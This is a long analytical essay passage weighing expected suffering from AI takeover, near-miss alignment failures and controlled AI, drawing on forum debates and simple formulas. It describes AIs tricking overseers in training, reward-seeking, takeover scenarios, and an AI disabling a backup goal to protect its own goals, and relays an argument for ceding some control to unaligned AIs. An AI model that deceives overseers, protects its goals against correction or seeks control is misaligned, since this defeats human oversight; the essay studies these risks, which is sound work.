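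In the discussion of Davidson's note *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed with Davidson only for worlds in which alignment is easy. He expected companies to rely much more on reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes, which he thought would make alignment harder. AI takeovers would then be more likely, and the AIs that took over would have worse values. Another reader argued that an AI smart enough to take over would behave well in training whatever its goals were, so its good behaviour would be little evidence of good values.

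Davidson himself had raised a similar concern. Much future training may consist of automatically scored tasks such as software engineering, which could give AIs drives such as using resources well and avoiding anything the task doesn't require. He thought such AIs might waste large parts of the future, although he expected them to create a lot that humans value. Later experiments support the concern, since versions of OpenAI's o3 became much more inclined to pursue high grades as training continued.

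These replies are stronger against Davidson's overall conclusion than against his point about cruelty. If Hubinger is right, AIs that take over will be more alien, which is worse for anyone who wants human life to flourish but would not necessarily cause more suffering. One reader in the LessWrong discussion objected that an AI is much more likely than a human to cause extinction, because hardly any human wants that. Another replied that extinction could be better than rule by people willing to impose severe suffering. For someone focused on reducing suffering, Davidson's comparison therefore depends mainly on how often human rulers are cruel and how far their cruelty extends.

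A further reply pointed out that power-hungry people care most about what happens around them and rarely have strong wishes about other galaxies. A dictator might then make life terrible nearby and leave most of the universe fairly pleasant. Another reader objected that many people have ugly opinions about how everyone should live, and that a dictator who wanted to live as long as physically possible might take all reachable matter to do so. That dictator would leave no room for free societies elsewhere, but would also have little reason to make distant people suffer.

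Another reader argued that the average takeover is the wrong comparison for someone deciding whether to work on alignment. The work makes the most difference in worlds where humanity barely solves alignment or barely fails. If it barely fails, the AIs are more likely to keep some human values. The reader thought this made these failures look somewhat better. From a suffering-focused view, they could be worse, because they include the near misses.

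### Counting lost good

Someone who counts only suffering can compare C, N and U directly. Someone who also values happiness has to subtract the suffering in each future from the good in it. Let H be the amount of happiness, S the amount of suffering, and w the weight of a unit of suffering relative to a unit of happiness:

value = H − wS

Suppose that, on average, a controlled AI produces 80 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, a near miss produces 20 and 3, and an uncontrolled AI produces none and 0.5. Their values are then

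- controlled: 80 − w
- nearly controlled: 20 − 3w
- uncontrolled: −0.5w.

For a classical utilitarian, w is 1, and the values are 79 for full control, 17 for the near miss and −0.5 for the uncontrolled AI. The near miss causes six times as much suffering as the uncontrolled AI but is much better because it keeps some of the good. If w is more than 8, the near miss is the worst of the three, and if w is more than 160, the uncontrolled AI is the best. People who agree about every prediction could therefore still disagree about whether a near miss is better than an uncontrolled AI.

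A person with w = 100 still prefers controlled AI to uncontrolled AI here, but a person with w = 1,000 doesn't. Both would count as downside-focused by Gloor's rough threshold. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges in its guide that reducing s-risks is less valuable for people who expect an advanced civilisation to be very good overall.

In the model, an uncontrolled AI produces no happiness. This assumption is reasonable for a paperclip maximizer, but several writers doubt that it holds for unaligned AIs in general.

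### Whether an unaligned AI could be valuable

In a 2018 post, "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested that an unaligned AI might be valuable even by human standards. He calls an AI aligned with a person if it tries to do what that person wants, so an unaligned AI could have excellent values that nobody asked it to have. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, an essay from a 2023 AI safety research programme, analyses this idea.

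Christiano thought people were too quick to welcome AIs as humanity's descendants. People compare AIs to children, but he thought it was equally accurate to compare them to corporations. Optimists imagine our automated children spreading through space and making some strange form of art, but we could just as realistically imagine an automated PepsiCo doing so in pursuit of some strange form of profit. He did not rule out that this would be valuable, but he thought neither comparison was good enough to settle the matter.

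An unaligned AI might be valuable if it came from a simulated civilisation that had evolved values somewhat like ours. A reader of Christiano's post objected that if we would rather hand the universe to such an AI than accept a 10 percent risk of extinction, we must already expect it to share much of what we value. It would then be aligned in practice, even if nobody had aligned it on purpose. The possibility is still just as important, but the objection suggests that the value would come from the AI's similarity to us, and an AI that was only similar could be a near miss.

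Matthew Barnett goes further than Christiano. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he argues that an unaligned AI might well be conscious, and suggests that many people expect it to be nearly worthless because they picture a paperclip maximizer. He adds that even if AI consciousness is less certain than human consciousness, some AIs might be more conscious than humans or more inclined to promote happiness, and most humans are not strongly motivated by utilitarian aims. He tentatively concludes that alignment work might be neutral for a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible no matter who has it. He finds it more clearly beneficial for people who want the human species to survive or who care most about those alive now.

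A common argument for slowing AI down, as described in *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, is that a delay makes AI less likely to wipe out all future human generations, and that this matters far more than the medical advances people would miss. For a total utilitarian, the argument is incomplete until we know how well the AIs that replaced those generations would live. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett calls the preference for human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial point of view. He would give unaligned AIs some control over the future, just as he would give some to children who did not share all his values.

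Critics answered that the welfare of working AIs would be a small part of the total. One critic, replying to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, predicted that most future beings would be created for non-economic reasons. Computation devoted to creating happiness could produce far more of it per unit than computation used for work. If it produced 1,000 times as much, an aligned civilisation that used 10 percent of its resources to create happiness would produce 100 times as much as an AI economy that used all its resources for work. The critic still did not think this made a clear and strong case that unaligned AI would be less valuable.

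Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, found it "pretty wild" to expect AIs with unknown values to serve total utilitarian aims better than humans, some of whom are total utilitarians. Barnett asked whether the same worry applied to future generations, whose values we don't know either. Shah replied that he shares much more background with future humans than with an unaligned AI, so he expects their values to be closer to his.

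Barnett's argument is awkward for suffering-focused people. If unaligned AIs are more likely to be conscious than we thought, they are more likely to suffer as well as to be happy, which raises U along with the happiness under uncontrolled AI. The critics' point about dedicated computation also applies to suffering. A cruel ruler could produce much more suffering per unit of resources than an AI that caused it incidentally, which is why the one case in 1,000 contributed so much to C.

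### An estimate of 10 to 30 percent

In a 2023 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, tried to quantify how much value would be lost in an AI takeover. Greenblatt estimated that AIs that took over would achieve 10 to 30 percent of the value of human control, and that aliens would achieve 50 to 90 percent.

Barnett found this bizarre, because AIs learn from human writing and people will try hard to give them good values, whereas aliens have neither connection to us. Greenblatt replied that he was judging only AIs that had taken over, and that a takeover was strong evidence that their builders had failed. He described an AI that learns from the equivalent of 100 million years of low-quality text and is then rewarded for results, including in many cases where it has carefully tricked its overseers. Barnett didn't consider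 a takeover such strong evidence. He pointed out that evolution and culture also reward humans for deception, and that a person might answer dishonestly if asked what they would do as dictator of the world.

Greenblatt also preferred human control for a reason that did not depend on humans having especially good values. People who keep control can use AI for research and moral philosophy, think for a long time, and then decide who or what should inherit the future. An AI takeover removes that choice. This argument assumes that the people in charge would reflect, which a vengeful or self-satisfied ruler might never do.

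When Greenblatt asked for numbers, Barnett considered AI built the next day and valued it at 100 percent if aligned and 15 percent if unaligned. The 15 percent was well within Greenblatt's range. They disagreed more about delay. Barnett valued aligned AI built a century later at only 50 percent, because he cares most about the people, relationships and values that exist now, and many of those will be gone by then.

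Neither claimed much precision. Barnett said he had not thought much about the exact numbers. Greenblatt had spent about one working day on the question, and guessed that the researchers whose judgement he would trust had together spent less than three years of full-time work on it.

Their percentages are also hard to use to compare near misses with uncontrolled AI. "AI takeover" includes both, so an average of 20 percent could come from near misses at 40 percent and uncontrolled AIs at zero, or the other way round. The percentages also describe only overall value. To a classical utilitarian, a future with 20 units of happiness and no suffering is as good as one with 120 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, but a suffering-focused person would consider the second far worse.

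### Futures that are neither excellent nor worthless

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects Dichotomy, the assumption that every future is either nearly perfect or almost worthless. If Dichotomy were true, near misses and uncontrolled AIs would usually both be worth about zero, so a classical utilitarian would only need to consider the chance of success.

Forethought separates two ways in which an action can improve the future. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it, with b marking the baseline and x marking the result of the action. The gain is

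(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

The first term is the benefit of making a catastrophe less likely, and the second is the benefit of making the other futures better. In Forethought's example, a world government removes a 1 percent risk of extinction but makes the future 5 percent less valuable by locking in authoritarian rule. If K_b is 100, the first term is +1 and the second is −5, so the world is worse off overall. Securing control of AI by giving that control to a narrow group could cause a similar loss.

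Its main argument against Dichotomy is that different groups may divide up space. One group might use its share superbly while another wastes its own, so the total value could be anywhere between excellent and worthless. Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy, because if we are unsure whether futures cluster at the extremes or spread out, our overall forecast should usually include many futures in between. Forethought considers an exception, in which the best futures would be much better if Dichotomy were true than if it were false, but finds little reason to expect this.

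Divided territory could also produce a future that is partly excellent and partly terrible. Suppose humane groups control 99 percent of the resources and a cruel group controls 1 percent, and that the humane groups produce as much happiness per unit of resources as the cruel group produces suffering. A classical utilitarian might call this a success. A suffering-focused person with w = 100 would see a small net loss, because the suffering would count as 100 units against 99 of happiness.

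Forethought also discusses moral views on which goodness has a limit but badness does not. For example, a happy civilisation in one solar system might already be about as good as a future can be, while a hellish civilisation always becomes about ten times worse when it grows ten times larger. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach, so the worst possible future would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. On this view, human survival has negative expected value if the chance of the worst future is above about one in 10²². Forethought presents this as a problem for defending Dichotomy by claiming that goodness has a limit. On such a view, someone can value happiness and still worry mostly about the worst near misses and the cruellest controlled AIs.

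The rankings below use the invented figures above for the views that weigh happiness against suffering. The view that prioritizes people alive today needs separate assumptions, because a paradise for new minds would not benefit people who had died.

| Moral view | Ranking, best first | Assumptions | What could change the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness and suffering count equally | Controlled, nearly controlled, uncontrolled | Control usually leads to good futures, and near misses keep more happiness than uncontrolled AI creates | Frequent goal reversals could put near misses last, and happy unaligned AIs could put uncontrolled AI second |
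| Suffering counts 1,000 times as much | Uncontrolled, controlled, nearly controlled | Uncontrolled AI causes the least suffering and near misses the most | Humane rulers who pay to prevent incidental suffering could put controlled AI first |
| People alive today come first | Controlled, nearly controlled, uncontrolled | Rulers protect everyone, near-miss AIs keep people alive in decent conditions, and uncontrolled AIs kill them | A near-miss AI that keeps people alive in misery could be worse than one that kills them |

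## Combining the estimates and testing them

Tomasik scored a typical rogue AI and a human-inspired AI on two separate lists, in arbitrary units, with negative numbers for suffering caused and positive ones for suffering prevented. He calls all the numbers made up. Adding them up shows how such a comparison works and how easily its result can reverse, but we can't use them to determine which AI is worse.

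| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines in workers, virtual scientists and parts of the AI | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and research simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Actions humans would consider crazy or extreme | −10 | none |
| Wild animals that environmentalists insist on preserving | none | −0.2 |
| Environmentalists' simulations of nature | none | −3 |
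| Simulations that people value for their own sake | none | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | none | −15 |
| Changes to physics that make room for more computation | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | none | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

He gives no totals himself. By simple addition, the human-inspired AI comes out about 9 percent worse.

Tomasik thinks human empathy could make both subroutines and experiments more humane, but he still gives subroutines a worse score under the human-inspired AI because human values are varied and often need constant computation, which a finished paperclip doesn't. The −100 for simulations covers cases such as violent video games with conscious monsters, or a simulated party where spiders on the ceiling eat insects that nobody thought about. He doesn't expect most such simulations to contain intense suffering, but the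 penalty is large because there might be so many of them. His entry for physics is a little lower under the human-inspired AI because some people might object to, for example, re-creating the Holocaust in new parts of the cosmos.

### How easily the order changes

Halving the entry for simulations that people value for their own sake raises the human-inspired AI's total to −178.2, which makes the rogue AI the worse of the two. Cutting that entry by 18 percent, or raising the rogue AI's entry for experiments from 80 to about 98, would make the totals equal. Removing all sadists doesn't change the ranking, because the human-inspired AI still scores −213.2, slightly worse than the rogue AI.

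We can also let all the entries vary at once. Suppose the standard deviation of each entry is half its size and the errors are independent. The standard deviation of the difference between the totals is then

½ × √(20² + 80² + 10² + … + 50²) ≈ 99.

The actual difference is 18.2. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is only about a 57 percent chance that the human-inspired AI is worse. The errors are probably larger than the assumed half of each estimate, since nobody knows most of these quantities to within a factor of ten.

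Some errors affect both lists. If digital minds suffer only a tenth as much as Tomasik supposed, nearly every entry shrinks by the same factor and the order stays the same. But doubts about sentience probably apply more strongly to a factory robot than to a person in a simulation created to contain people, so those doubts would make the human-inspired AI look worse by comparison.

The biggest single change comes from the rogue AI's goal. If that goal is to minimize something, such as cancer, Tomasik changes the entry for physics from −100 to +50, assuming that expanding the universe is twice as easy as shrinking it. This brings the rogue AI's total to −60. If a quarter of rogue AIs were minimizers, the average would be −172.5, which is better than either figure for the human-inspired AI. A minimizer would have to do about 2.4 times as much suffering computation as a maximizer to cancel the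 150-unit change in the physics entry. But if no AI can change how much universe there is, both kinds of rogue AI score −110 and the human-inspired AI scores −158.2.

### What extra safety work has to achieve

Tomasik's rogue AI corresponds to U, the expected suffering from uncontrolled AI, and his human-inspired AI roughly to C, the expected suffering from controlled AI. He has no entry for near misses, so any value of N is an added assumption. One could remove the +50 from the human-inspired list, on the grounds that an AI that resists correction won't let people use what they learn about reducing suffering. That gives 278.2 units of suffering, or about 300 after adding 22 for badly made minds. But if one near miss in 1,000 were a full reversal that caused 700,000 units, the average would be about 1,000.

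Even exact values of U, N and C wouldn't settle whether to do more safety work, because that depends on what the extra work changes. Let a be the probability that it moves from uncontrolled to nearly controlled AI, and b the probability that it moves from nearly controlled to controlled AI. A project that goes the whole way counts in both. Expected suffering, S, then changes by

ΔS = a(N − U) − b(N − C).

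When near misses are the worst outcome, the first step adds suffering and the second removes it. The work reduces suffering only if

b/a > (N − U)/(N − C).

With U at 210, the threshold on the right depends on the other two values as follows:

| Controlled (C) | Nearly controlled (N) | Threshold for b/a |
|---|---|---|
| 178.2 | 300 | 0.74 |
| 178.2 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| 228.2 | 300 | 1.25 |
| 228.2 | 1,000 | 1.02 |

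In the first row, for every percentage point that the work moves out of uncontrolled AI, it has to move at least 0.74 points into full control. In the third row, it has to move at least 1.25 points, which is possible because the work can also bring full control to projects that would otherwise have been near misses.

The fraction on the right is also the break-even value of q, the share of close attempts that succeed completely. Unlike q, which covers all close attempts, b/a measures only the effect of the extra work. A field could therefore have a low q even when each new result turns several near misses into successes.

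Making near misses worse changes the threshold less than one might expect, because the threshold approaches 1 as N grows, from below if C is less than U and from above if C is greater. So if b is at least as large as a and full control causes less suffering than no control, the work reduces suffering however bad near misses are. If b is no larger than a and full control causes more suffering than no control, the work increases it. We need a figure for N only in the remaining cases.

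All of this assumes that near misses are the worst outcome, but they might involve less suffering than the others. Suppose N is 150 and C is 178.2. Moving an AI from uncontrolled to nearly controlled then prevents 60 units of suffering, and moving it from nearly to fully controlled adds 28.2. Someone who counted only suffering would prefer nearly controlled AI to both alternatives, although giving happiness a small weight could change that.

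### The curve of near-miss risk

Tomasik puts the risk of accidentally creating suffering humans near zero for an AI with completely random goals. The risk is higher for an almost friendly AI that nobody can switch off, and lower again if people successfully control the AI, because they should notice and fix the problem. This near-miss risk therefore rises and then falls as alignment work increases, as tax revenue does on the Laffer curve when the tax rate goes up.

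At the top of the curve, a equals b, since as much probability enters the near-miss class as leaves it. The peak of near-miss risk and the peak of total suffering are in different places, however, and a small model shows why. Let x stand for alignment effort, from 0 to 1. Suppose that x is the probability that a project gets close to human values, and also the probability that a close project succeeds. The near-miss risk is x(1 − x), which peaks at 25 percent when x is 0.5. Expected suffering is

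S = (1 − x)U + x(1 − x)N + x²C.

With U at 210, N at 300 and C at 178.2, expected suffering is 210 + 90x − 121.8x². It rises to about 227 when x is 0.37, then falls, returning to 210 when x is 0.74. It starts to fall while near-miss risk is still rising, because successes are already replacing some uncontrolled AIs, which would have caused more suffering. If N is 1,000 instead, suffering peaks at about 400 and returns to 210 only when x is 0.96. If C is 228.2 and N is 300, it never returns to 210, because even complete success leads to more suffering than no effort.

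Between 0.37 and 0.74, extra work reduces suffering even though the work done up to that point has increased it overall, so someone could regret that alignment research began and still want more of it now.

The effect of a contribution depends on where the field will be when someone builds the first superintelligence. If x is 0.2 today and will reach 0.8 by then, a contribution made today raises the final value of x, at a point where the curve slopes downward. The early, harmful part of the curve is a reason for caution mainly if the field is likely to stop there, for instance because time runs out.

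### Which side of the peak we are on

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that random goals were never a likely outcome. In the forum discussion *Why does any particular AI safety work reduce s-risks more*, he distinguished three cases: an AI could try to do what a human wants, something "weirdly and vaguely related" to it, or something totally random. All developers want their AI to do what they intend, so even those with no interest in long-term risk will try the obvious techniques. Byrnes thought those techniques would rule out random goals but not produce the intended ones.

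Byrnes compared the problem to darts. The bullseye is worth many points, some other parts of the board have very negative scores, and a dart that misses the board scores zero. If players usually missed the board, improving their aim a little could do harm. He expected players to hit the board by default, so better aim would only bring them closer to the bullseye.

In the formula, his claim means that a is close to zero. Extra work then reduces suffering whenever N is greater than C, regardless of the size of U.

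The person who had started the discussion doubted both parts of this. More safety work might keep making an AI more interested in sentient beings until its values fully match human ones, and so lead to more sentient beings and more conflict over them. If that raises the risk of suffering when the AI's values are far from human ones, it is unclear why it wouldn't also do so when they are close. Any reason for a difference has to be a specific danger that shrinks as the AI's values improve, such as badly made minds or sign errors. Threats against a compassionate AI don't qualify, because they remain possible even if safety work succeeds completely.

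Byrnes limited his claim to the type of AI he works on. He said an AI of another design might plausibly end up with a goal like wanting its field of view to be all white, even after reasonable efforts to prevent this. His middle category is also much wider than Gloor's near misses. It would include a reward-seeker, which would count as uncontrolled if it gained power. Uncontrolled AI could therefore still be likely even if Byrnes is right that totally random goals are unlikely, and *a* may be well above zero.

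To find out, researchers would have to see how the mix of outcomes changes as safety work increases. Suppose they train three groups of 100 models, with more safety training in each group, and can somehow tell what goals the models have:

| Safety training | Unrelated goals | Almost the intended goals | Intended goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Moderate | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Extensive | 45 | 15 | 40 |

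If models move only towards the intended goals, going from little to moderate training gives a = 20 and b = 10, so b/a is 0.5, which is below every threshold in the earlier table. Going from moderate to extensive training gives a = 15 and b = 25, so b/a is about 1.7, which is above every threshold.

Nobody can yet do this experiment properly, because tests can't reliably distinguish a reward-seeker (first column) from a helpful model (last column). Interpretability tools might eventually separate them. Even then, the ratio for today's models might not hold for a superintelligence.

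### What people have concluded

In *My Donation Recommendations*, Tomasik guessed that the work of one organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, had about a 62 percent chance of being net positive by negative utilitarian standards and a 38 percent chance of being net negative. He scored the expected value of supporting MIRI at 35, plus or minus 300, and that of supporting the Foundational Research Institute, which he co-founded, at 200, plus or minus 400. He suggested reading these ranges as roughly 75 percent confidence intervals.

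Even with a 62 percent chance of doing good, the expected value would be negative if the harm in the bad cases were more than 1.6 times as large as the benefit in the good ones. A ratio that large is easy to imagine, because the most extreme near misses are much worse than the default. Tomasik evidently allowed for some of this, since he still expected substantial benefits from MIRI's work. The score also reflects how much MIRI needed money, and he lowered it in 2018, when it had become less short of funds. He has since called the details of the page slightly outdated, and his later summary recommends two groups that work specifically on risks of astronomical suffering.

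In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor rated alignment work "(Probably) positive" with "high variance". A compassionate superintelligence would accept some inefficiency to avoid suffering in its workers and simulations, so successful alignment would prevent most of the suffering that an indifferent AI would cause. But progress in alignment also moves failures closer to human values. Gloor coined the term "aligned-ish AI" for the outcomes that alignment work makes more likely, which include both very good and very bad ones.

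He expected the vast majority of flawed outcomes to contain no more suffering than a typical unaligned AI would cause, but a few to be exceptionally bad. In the units used above, a typical near miss would then be 210 or less. If the exceptions raised the average to 220 and C were 178.2, the threshold for b/a would be only 0.24, and much ordinary alignment work would meet it. If they raised the average to 1,000, the threshold would be 0.96 again.

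Overall, Gloor judged alignment work roughly neutral or slightly positive when the people doing it pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive when they pay a lot. His optimism rested partly on a guess that many researchers would choose methods with several layers of protection anyway, because this is a sensible approach to an unfamiliar problem. He made an exception for a field under strong pressure from short timelines, where aiming for the best future and avoiding the worst might require different work.

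Another argument for a favourable verdict came from a participant in the discussion with Byrnes, who said that humanity's best option is a "Long Reflection", a period of careful thought before any irreversible decision, and that preventing AI catastrophes makes such a period more likely. Gloor had already objected to a general form of this argument, which recommends keeping humanity alive so that wiser descendants can decide about suffering. He argued that if thoughtful and modest people control the future, most of the bad outcomes have already been avoided. The suffering he worries about comes mainly from futures in which events pass a point of no return before such people can decide. The Long Reflection argument therefore lowers C only to the extent that the people who control the AI would stop to reflect.

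Byrnes believed that alignment research reduces the risk of astronomical suffering on balance, but he said he had no watertight argument and disclosed a conflict of interest because he works in the field. His opponent's position was closer to cluelessness, the view that the uncertainty is too deep for us to call an action good or bad in expectation. Byrnes replied with an analogy in which two equally skilled teams get an hour with the rulebook of a new board game. One team studies it while the other watches television, and he would bet on the team that studied. This is a good reply to the claim that planning is useless. But both teams want to win the same game, whereas the worry about near misses is that skilled work towards human values might increase suffering. The analogy therefore fits research on preventing sign errors much better than alignment work in general.

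*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* bases its doubts about alignment work on adding up both happiness and suffering, so it only weakly supports suffering-focused doubts about that work.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes tools for judging whether the organisation's own projects will reduce those risks or could make them worse, but it gives no overall verdict on alignment. One project promotes safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how AIs bargain that leave no party worse off. The organisation has studied when attempts to promote them might undermine them. Its plans for 2026 include working out under what conditions it can safely apply its research on personas and bargaining. Since a group devoted to this problem still has to check whether its most targeted work helps, nobody should be very confident about whether alignment research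 as a whole reduces or increases the risks.

### Errors in the calculation

A common mistake is to compare the wrong classes. Someone could see that −228.2 is worse than −210 and conclude that near misses make alignment work harmful, although neither list includes any near misses. We can spot this mistake when a conclusion about near misses stays the same whatever value we give N. Byrnes's dartboard can cause a similar confusion because he gives the bullseye points partly for peace and prosperity. If we count only suffering, a perfect throw scores at most zero, which is the score he gives a dart that misses the board.

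Another mistake is to let one rare case decide the result without saying so. When N is 1,000, about 700 units come from full reversals, which make up one in 1,000 near misses. If reversals are ten times rarer, N is 370 and the threshold falls from 0.96 to 0.83. We can find this kind of dependence by removing each rare case in turn and checking whether the answer changes. Leaving rare cases out permanently would also be wrong, since they may contain most of the expected suffering, so it is better to give the result both with and without them.

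The categories overlap, so it is easy to count the same suffering twice. A sadist who torments simulated people might appear under sadists, under simulations that people value for their own sake, and in a separate allowance for cruel rulers. If more than one entry would shrink in a world without sadists, the same victims may have been counted twice. Probabilities can also be counted twice. Tomasik gives his entries for changing physics "in expectation", so they already allow for the chance that the changes are impossible. Someone who multiplied his −100 by a 1 percent chance that such changes are possible would discount it twice.

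It is also a mistake to treat invented numbers as evidence because they have been through a formula. A number is probably invented if nobody can say what observation would change it. The decimal in 228.2 comes entirely from a guess of 0.2 about wild animals, and another guess on the same list is 100. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor similarly asks people not to call his map of possible s-risks "The likely future" because some of its scenarios may be highly improbable.

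DiGiovanni's *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* offers a way to test these conclusions. He calls an intervention robust to the extent that the case for it doesn't depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, such as ways of backfiring that nobody has thought of yet. He separates whether moving a broad target in a given direction would be good from questions about carrying out the intervention. Reducing the probability of near misses is good only if that probability shifts to better outcomes. Work could reduce near misses by making projects succeed, or by making them fail so badly that they end in uncontrolled AI. A team that aims for more successes may also produce more near misses along the way.

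Even when U and C are known only as ranges, the formula can sometimes show whether work would increase or reduce suffering. If near misses cause 1,000 units of suffering and U and C could each be anywhere from 100 to 400, the threshold for b/a could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.5. Work with a ratio of 0.5 would then increase suffering throughout these ranges, and work with a ratio of 2 would reduce it. For a ratio near 1, the direction of the effect would depend on whether full control causes less suffering than no control.

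## Choosing the kind of safety work

Safety work can reduce expected suffering by making a bad kind of outcome less likely, or by making it less bad when it happens. Work that moves probability from one class to another helps only if the new class is milder, so we need to know how the classes rank. Work that lowers the expected suffering within a class (U, N or C) helps whatever the ranking, provided the probabilities stay the same. Suppose near misses have a probability of 20 percent and builders learn to catch nine out of ten goal reversals, which lowers N from 1,000 to 370 in the earlier example. Expected suffering falls by 0.2 × 630, or 126 units, whether uncontrolled AI causes 100 units or 900.

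### What each ranking recommends

If uncontrolled AI causes the most suffering, even partial control is an improvement, so ordinary alignment research helps even when it falls short. If near misses are worst, the same research reduces suffering only when it turns enough of them into complete successes. In that case, someone focused on suffering would first try to make near misses rarer or milder. Tomasik, in his near-miss essay on Reducing Suffering, thinks people with this worry have more leverage by promoting research on avoiding near misses than by trying to change the total amount of alignment research.

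Nobody knows whether uncontrolled or nearly controlled AI is worse in expectation, which favours work that makes failures less severe. Gloor calls a measure *fail-safe* if it makes the outcome less bad when control fails. He argues that avoiding the worst outcomes may be much easier than getting everything right. A reliably good outcome requires the right people to build the AI, describe good values, find a way to install them, and protect the AI from bad decision theory and other hidden flaws. If each step independently had a 70 percent chance of success, all four would succeed only 24 percent of the time.

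Sotala and Gloor connect this approach to *maximin*, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Bostrom had rejected maximin because he took extinction as the worst case. Since extinction might happen whatever we do, he thought maximin implied that we should just enjoy ourselves now. Sotala and Gloor reply that some outcomes are worse than extinction, so under maximin we should prevent those. But maximin ignores probabilities. It would rank an action no higher for cutting the chance of a universe full of torment from 10 percent to one in a billion, because the worst case would still be possible. Expected suffering is a better guide, even when the estimates are rough.

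Gloor admits that his organisation was slow to look at fail-safe measures because it had focused on whether AI safety as a whole is net positive. He came to recommend dividing up the field, which makes the question easier because a check for sign errors can have a fairly clear effect even if nobody can add up the effects of the whole field.

### Solving the worst problems first

Gloor recommends *differential progress*, which here means solving the problems behind the worst near misses before the problems that keep AI goals far from human ones. Later progress would then be less likely to end in disaster.

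Suppose an alignment project moves 10 percentage points of probability from uncontrolled to nearly controlled AI, and 5 points from nearly controlled to controlled AI. With U at 210, C at 178.2 and N at 1,000, the project adds about 38 units of expected suffering. If other researchers have already lowered N to 370, it adds only about 6. The order of the alignment project and the work to lower N matters only because the first superintelligence might arrive after one is finished and before the other.

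Gloor would choose between approaches by asking how bad the outcome would be if each failed at its weakest point. For example, builders could write out an AI's goal explicitly or use *indirect normativity*, which tells the AI to work out what people would want after long reflection. An explicit goal might leave out digital minds, while indirect normativity might go wrong in the reflection or in the choice of whose values to start from. Sotala and Gloor give the example of Victorian London, where some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to such values could allow enormous suffering for the sake of propriety.

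They also recommend research on what makes a brain or a program suffer, and on the economics and game theory of extortion. Knowing what causes suffering could help in all three classes, since an AI could use that knowledge to design painless workers and its operators could use it to check whether new kinds of mind suffer. But it would also help a sadist or an extortionist.

Protective work and ordinary alignment work may be hard to separate in practice. Independent teams can catch a sign error by comparing their descriptions of human values, but they first have to write good descriptions, and that work also brings AI goals closer to human values.

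### Backup goals and harmless test goals

Gloor suggests giving an AI a simpler, less ambitious *backup goal* that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety criteria. Sotala and Gloor add that the AI could instead work to give humanity time to solve alignment carefully.

People with different values would have to agree on the criteria. In the earlier example with happiness, a near miss produced 20 units of happiness and 3 of suffering. Suppose the backup goal leaves the universe empty, which is worth zero. A classical utilitarian would rather keep the near miss, since they value it at 17. Someone who weights suffering more than about 6.7 times as heavily as happiness would prefer the empty universe. Both would probably accept a backup that takes over only in extreme cases, such as a full reversal.

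The switch to the backup also has to work. An AI with a flawed main goal would have a reason to disable the backup, because agents tend to protect their current goals. If builders use the AI's own judgement to check the criteria, the flaw might also affect the check.

Sotala and Gloor warn against giving an AI the backup goal of reducing suffering, though it seems a natural choice. If there are several superintelligences and one switches to caring only about reducing suffering, the others could create suffering to coerce it. A backup goal that gives nobody a reason to threaten suffering would be safer.

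Gloor proposes that developers who don't expect their system to become dangerous use *dummy goals* in early tests. A dummy goal should be easy to program and pose problems interesting enough to measure progress in general intelligence. It should also lead to a decent outcome if the AI unexpectedly becomes superintelligent during a test.

Such goals are hard to find. "Win as many games of chess as possible" is easy to program and test, but a superintelligence might fill galaxies with chess computers. "Win one game" is no safer if the AI then uses those galaxies to become ever more certain that it won, like the paperclip protector. A safe test goal would also need limits on time, resources and how much certainty the AI seeks. Gloor expected developers who already worry about safety to be more open to safety nets than those who don't, so dummy goals are likely to meet the most resistance from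 the developers who most need them.

### Separation from hyperexistential risk

Yudkowsky proposes that builders keep an AI's design far from any design that would produce an outcome worse than death, so that no small error could turn the AI into a torturer.

His reason is that a full description of what people want also identifies what they most want to avoid. Suppose V scores flourishing at 10, ordinary life at 0, death at −10 and torment at −1,000. An AI that maximises V chooses flourishing. If V's sign flips, the AI chooses torment, and it needs no new information because V already ranks torment last.

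Yudkowsky thinks builders can keep a powerful AI away from fates worse than death altogether, because these are a narrower set of outcomes than ordinary catastrophes. They are so bad that he considers even a very small reduction in their probability worthwhile. He doesn't think builders can keep a powerful AI as far from ordinary catastrophes, because one able to save the world would probably destroy it if someone removed its internal limits. He compares this to how a calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17 is close in design to one that answers −34. Engineers can only try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other.

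The decoy he considers, the piece of paper with a particular number written on it, is an extra term W in the AI's goal:

U = V + W.

The AI would have a reason to leave W out of its successor, because nobody would make the paper if U didn't single it out. Builders could instead choose an event that would sometimes happen anyway, so that removing W would not prevent it. They would then have to balance the weights so that the AI put only a small part of its effort into preventing the event and the rest into V.

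Baumann's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk describes another solution, from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. The AI's goal gives one excellent future a score of 1, another excellent future −1, and everything else 0. Under certain assumptions, maximising and minimising this goal both lead to an excellent future. But mediocre and terrible futures both score 0, so an AI that could no longer reach its chosen future would have no reason to prevent torment. It would also give up a fairly good world for the slightest chance of the excellent one.

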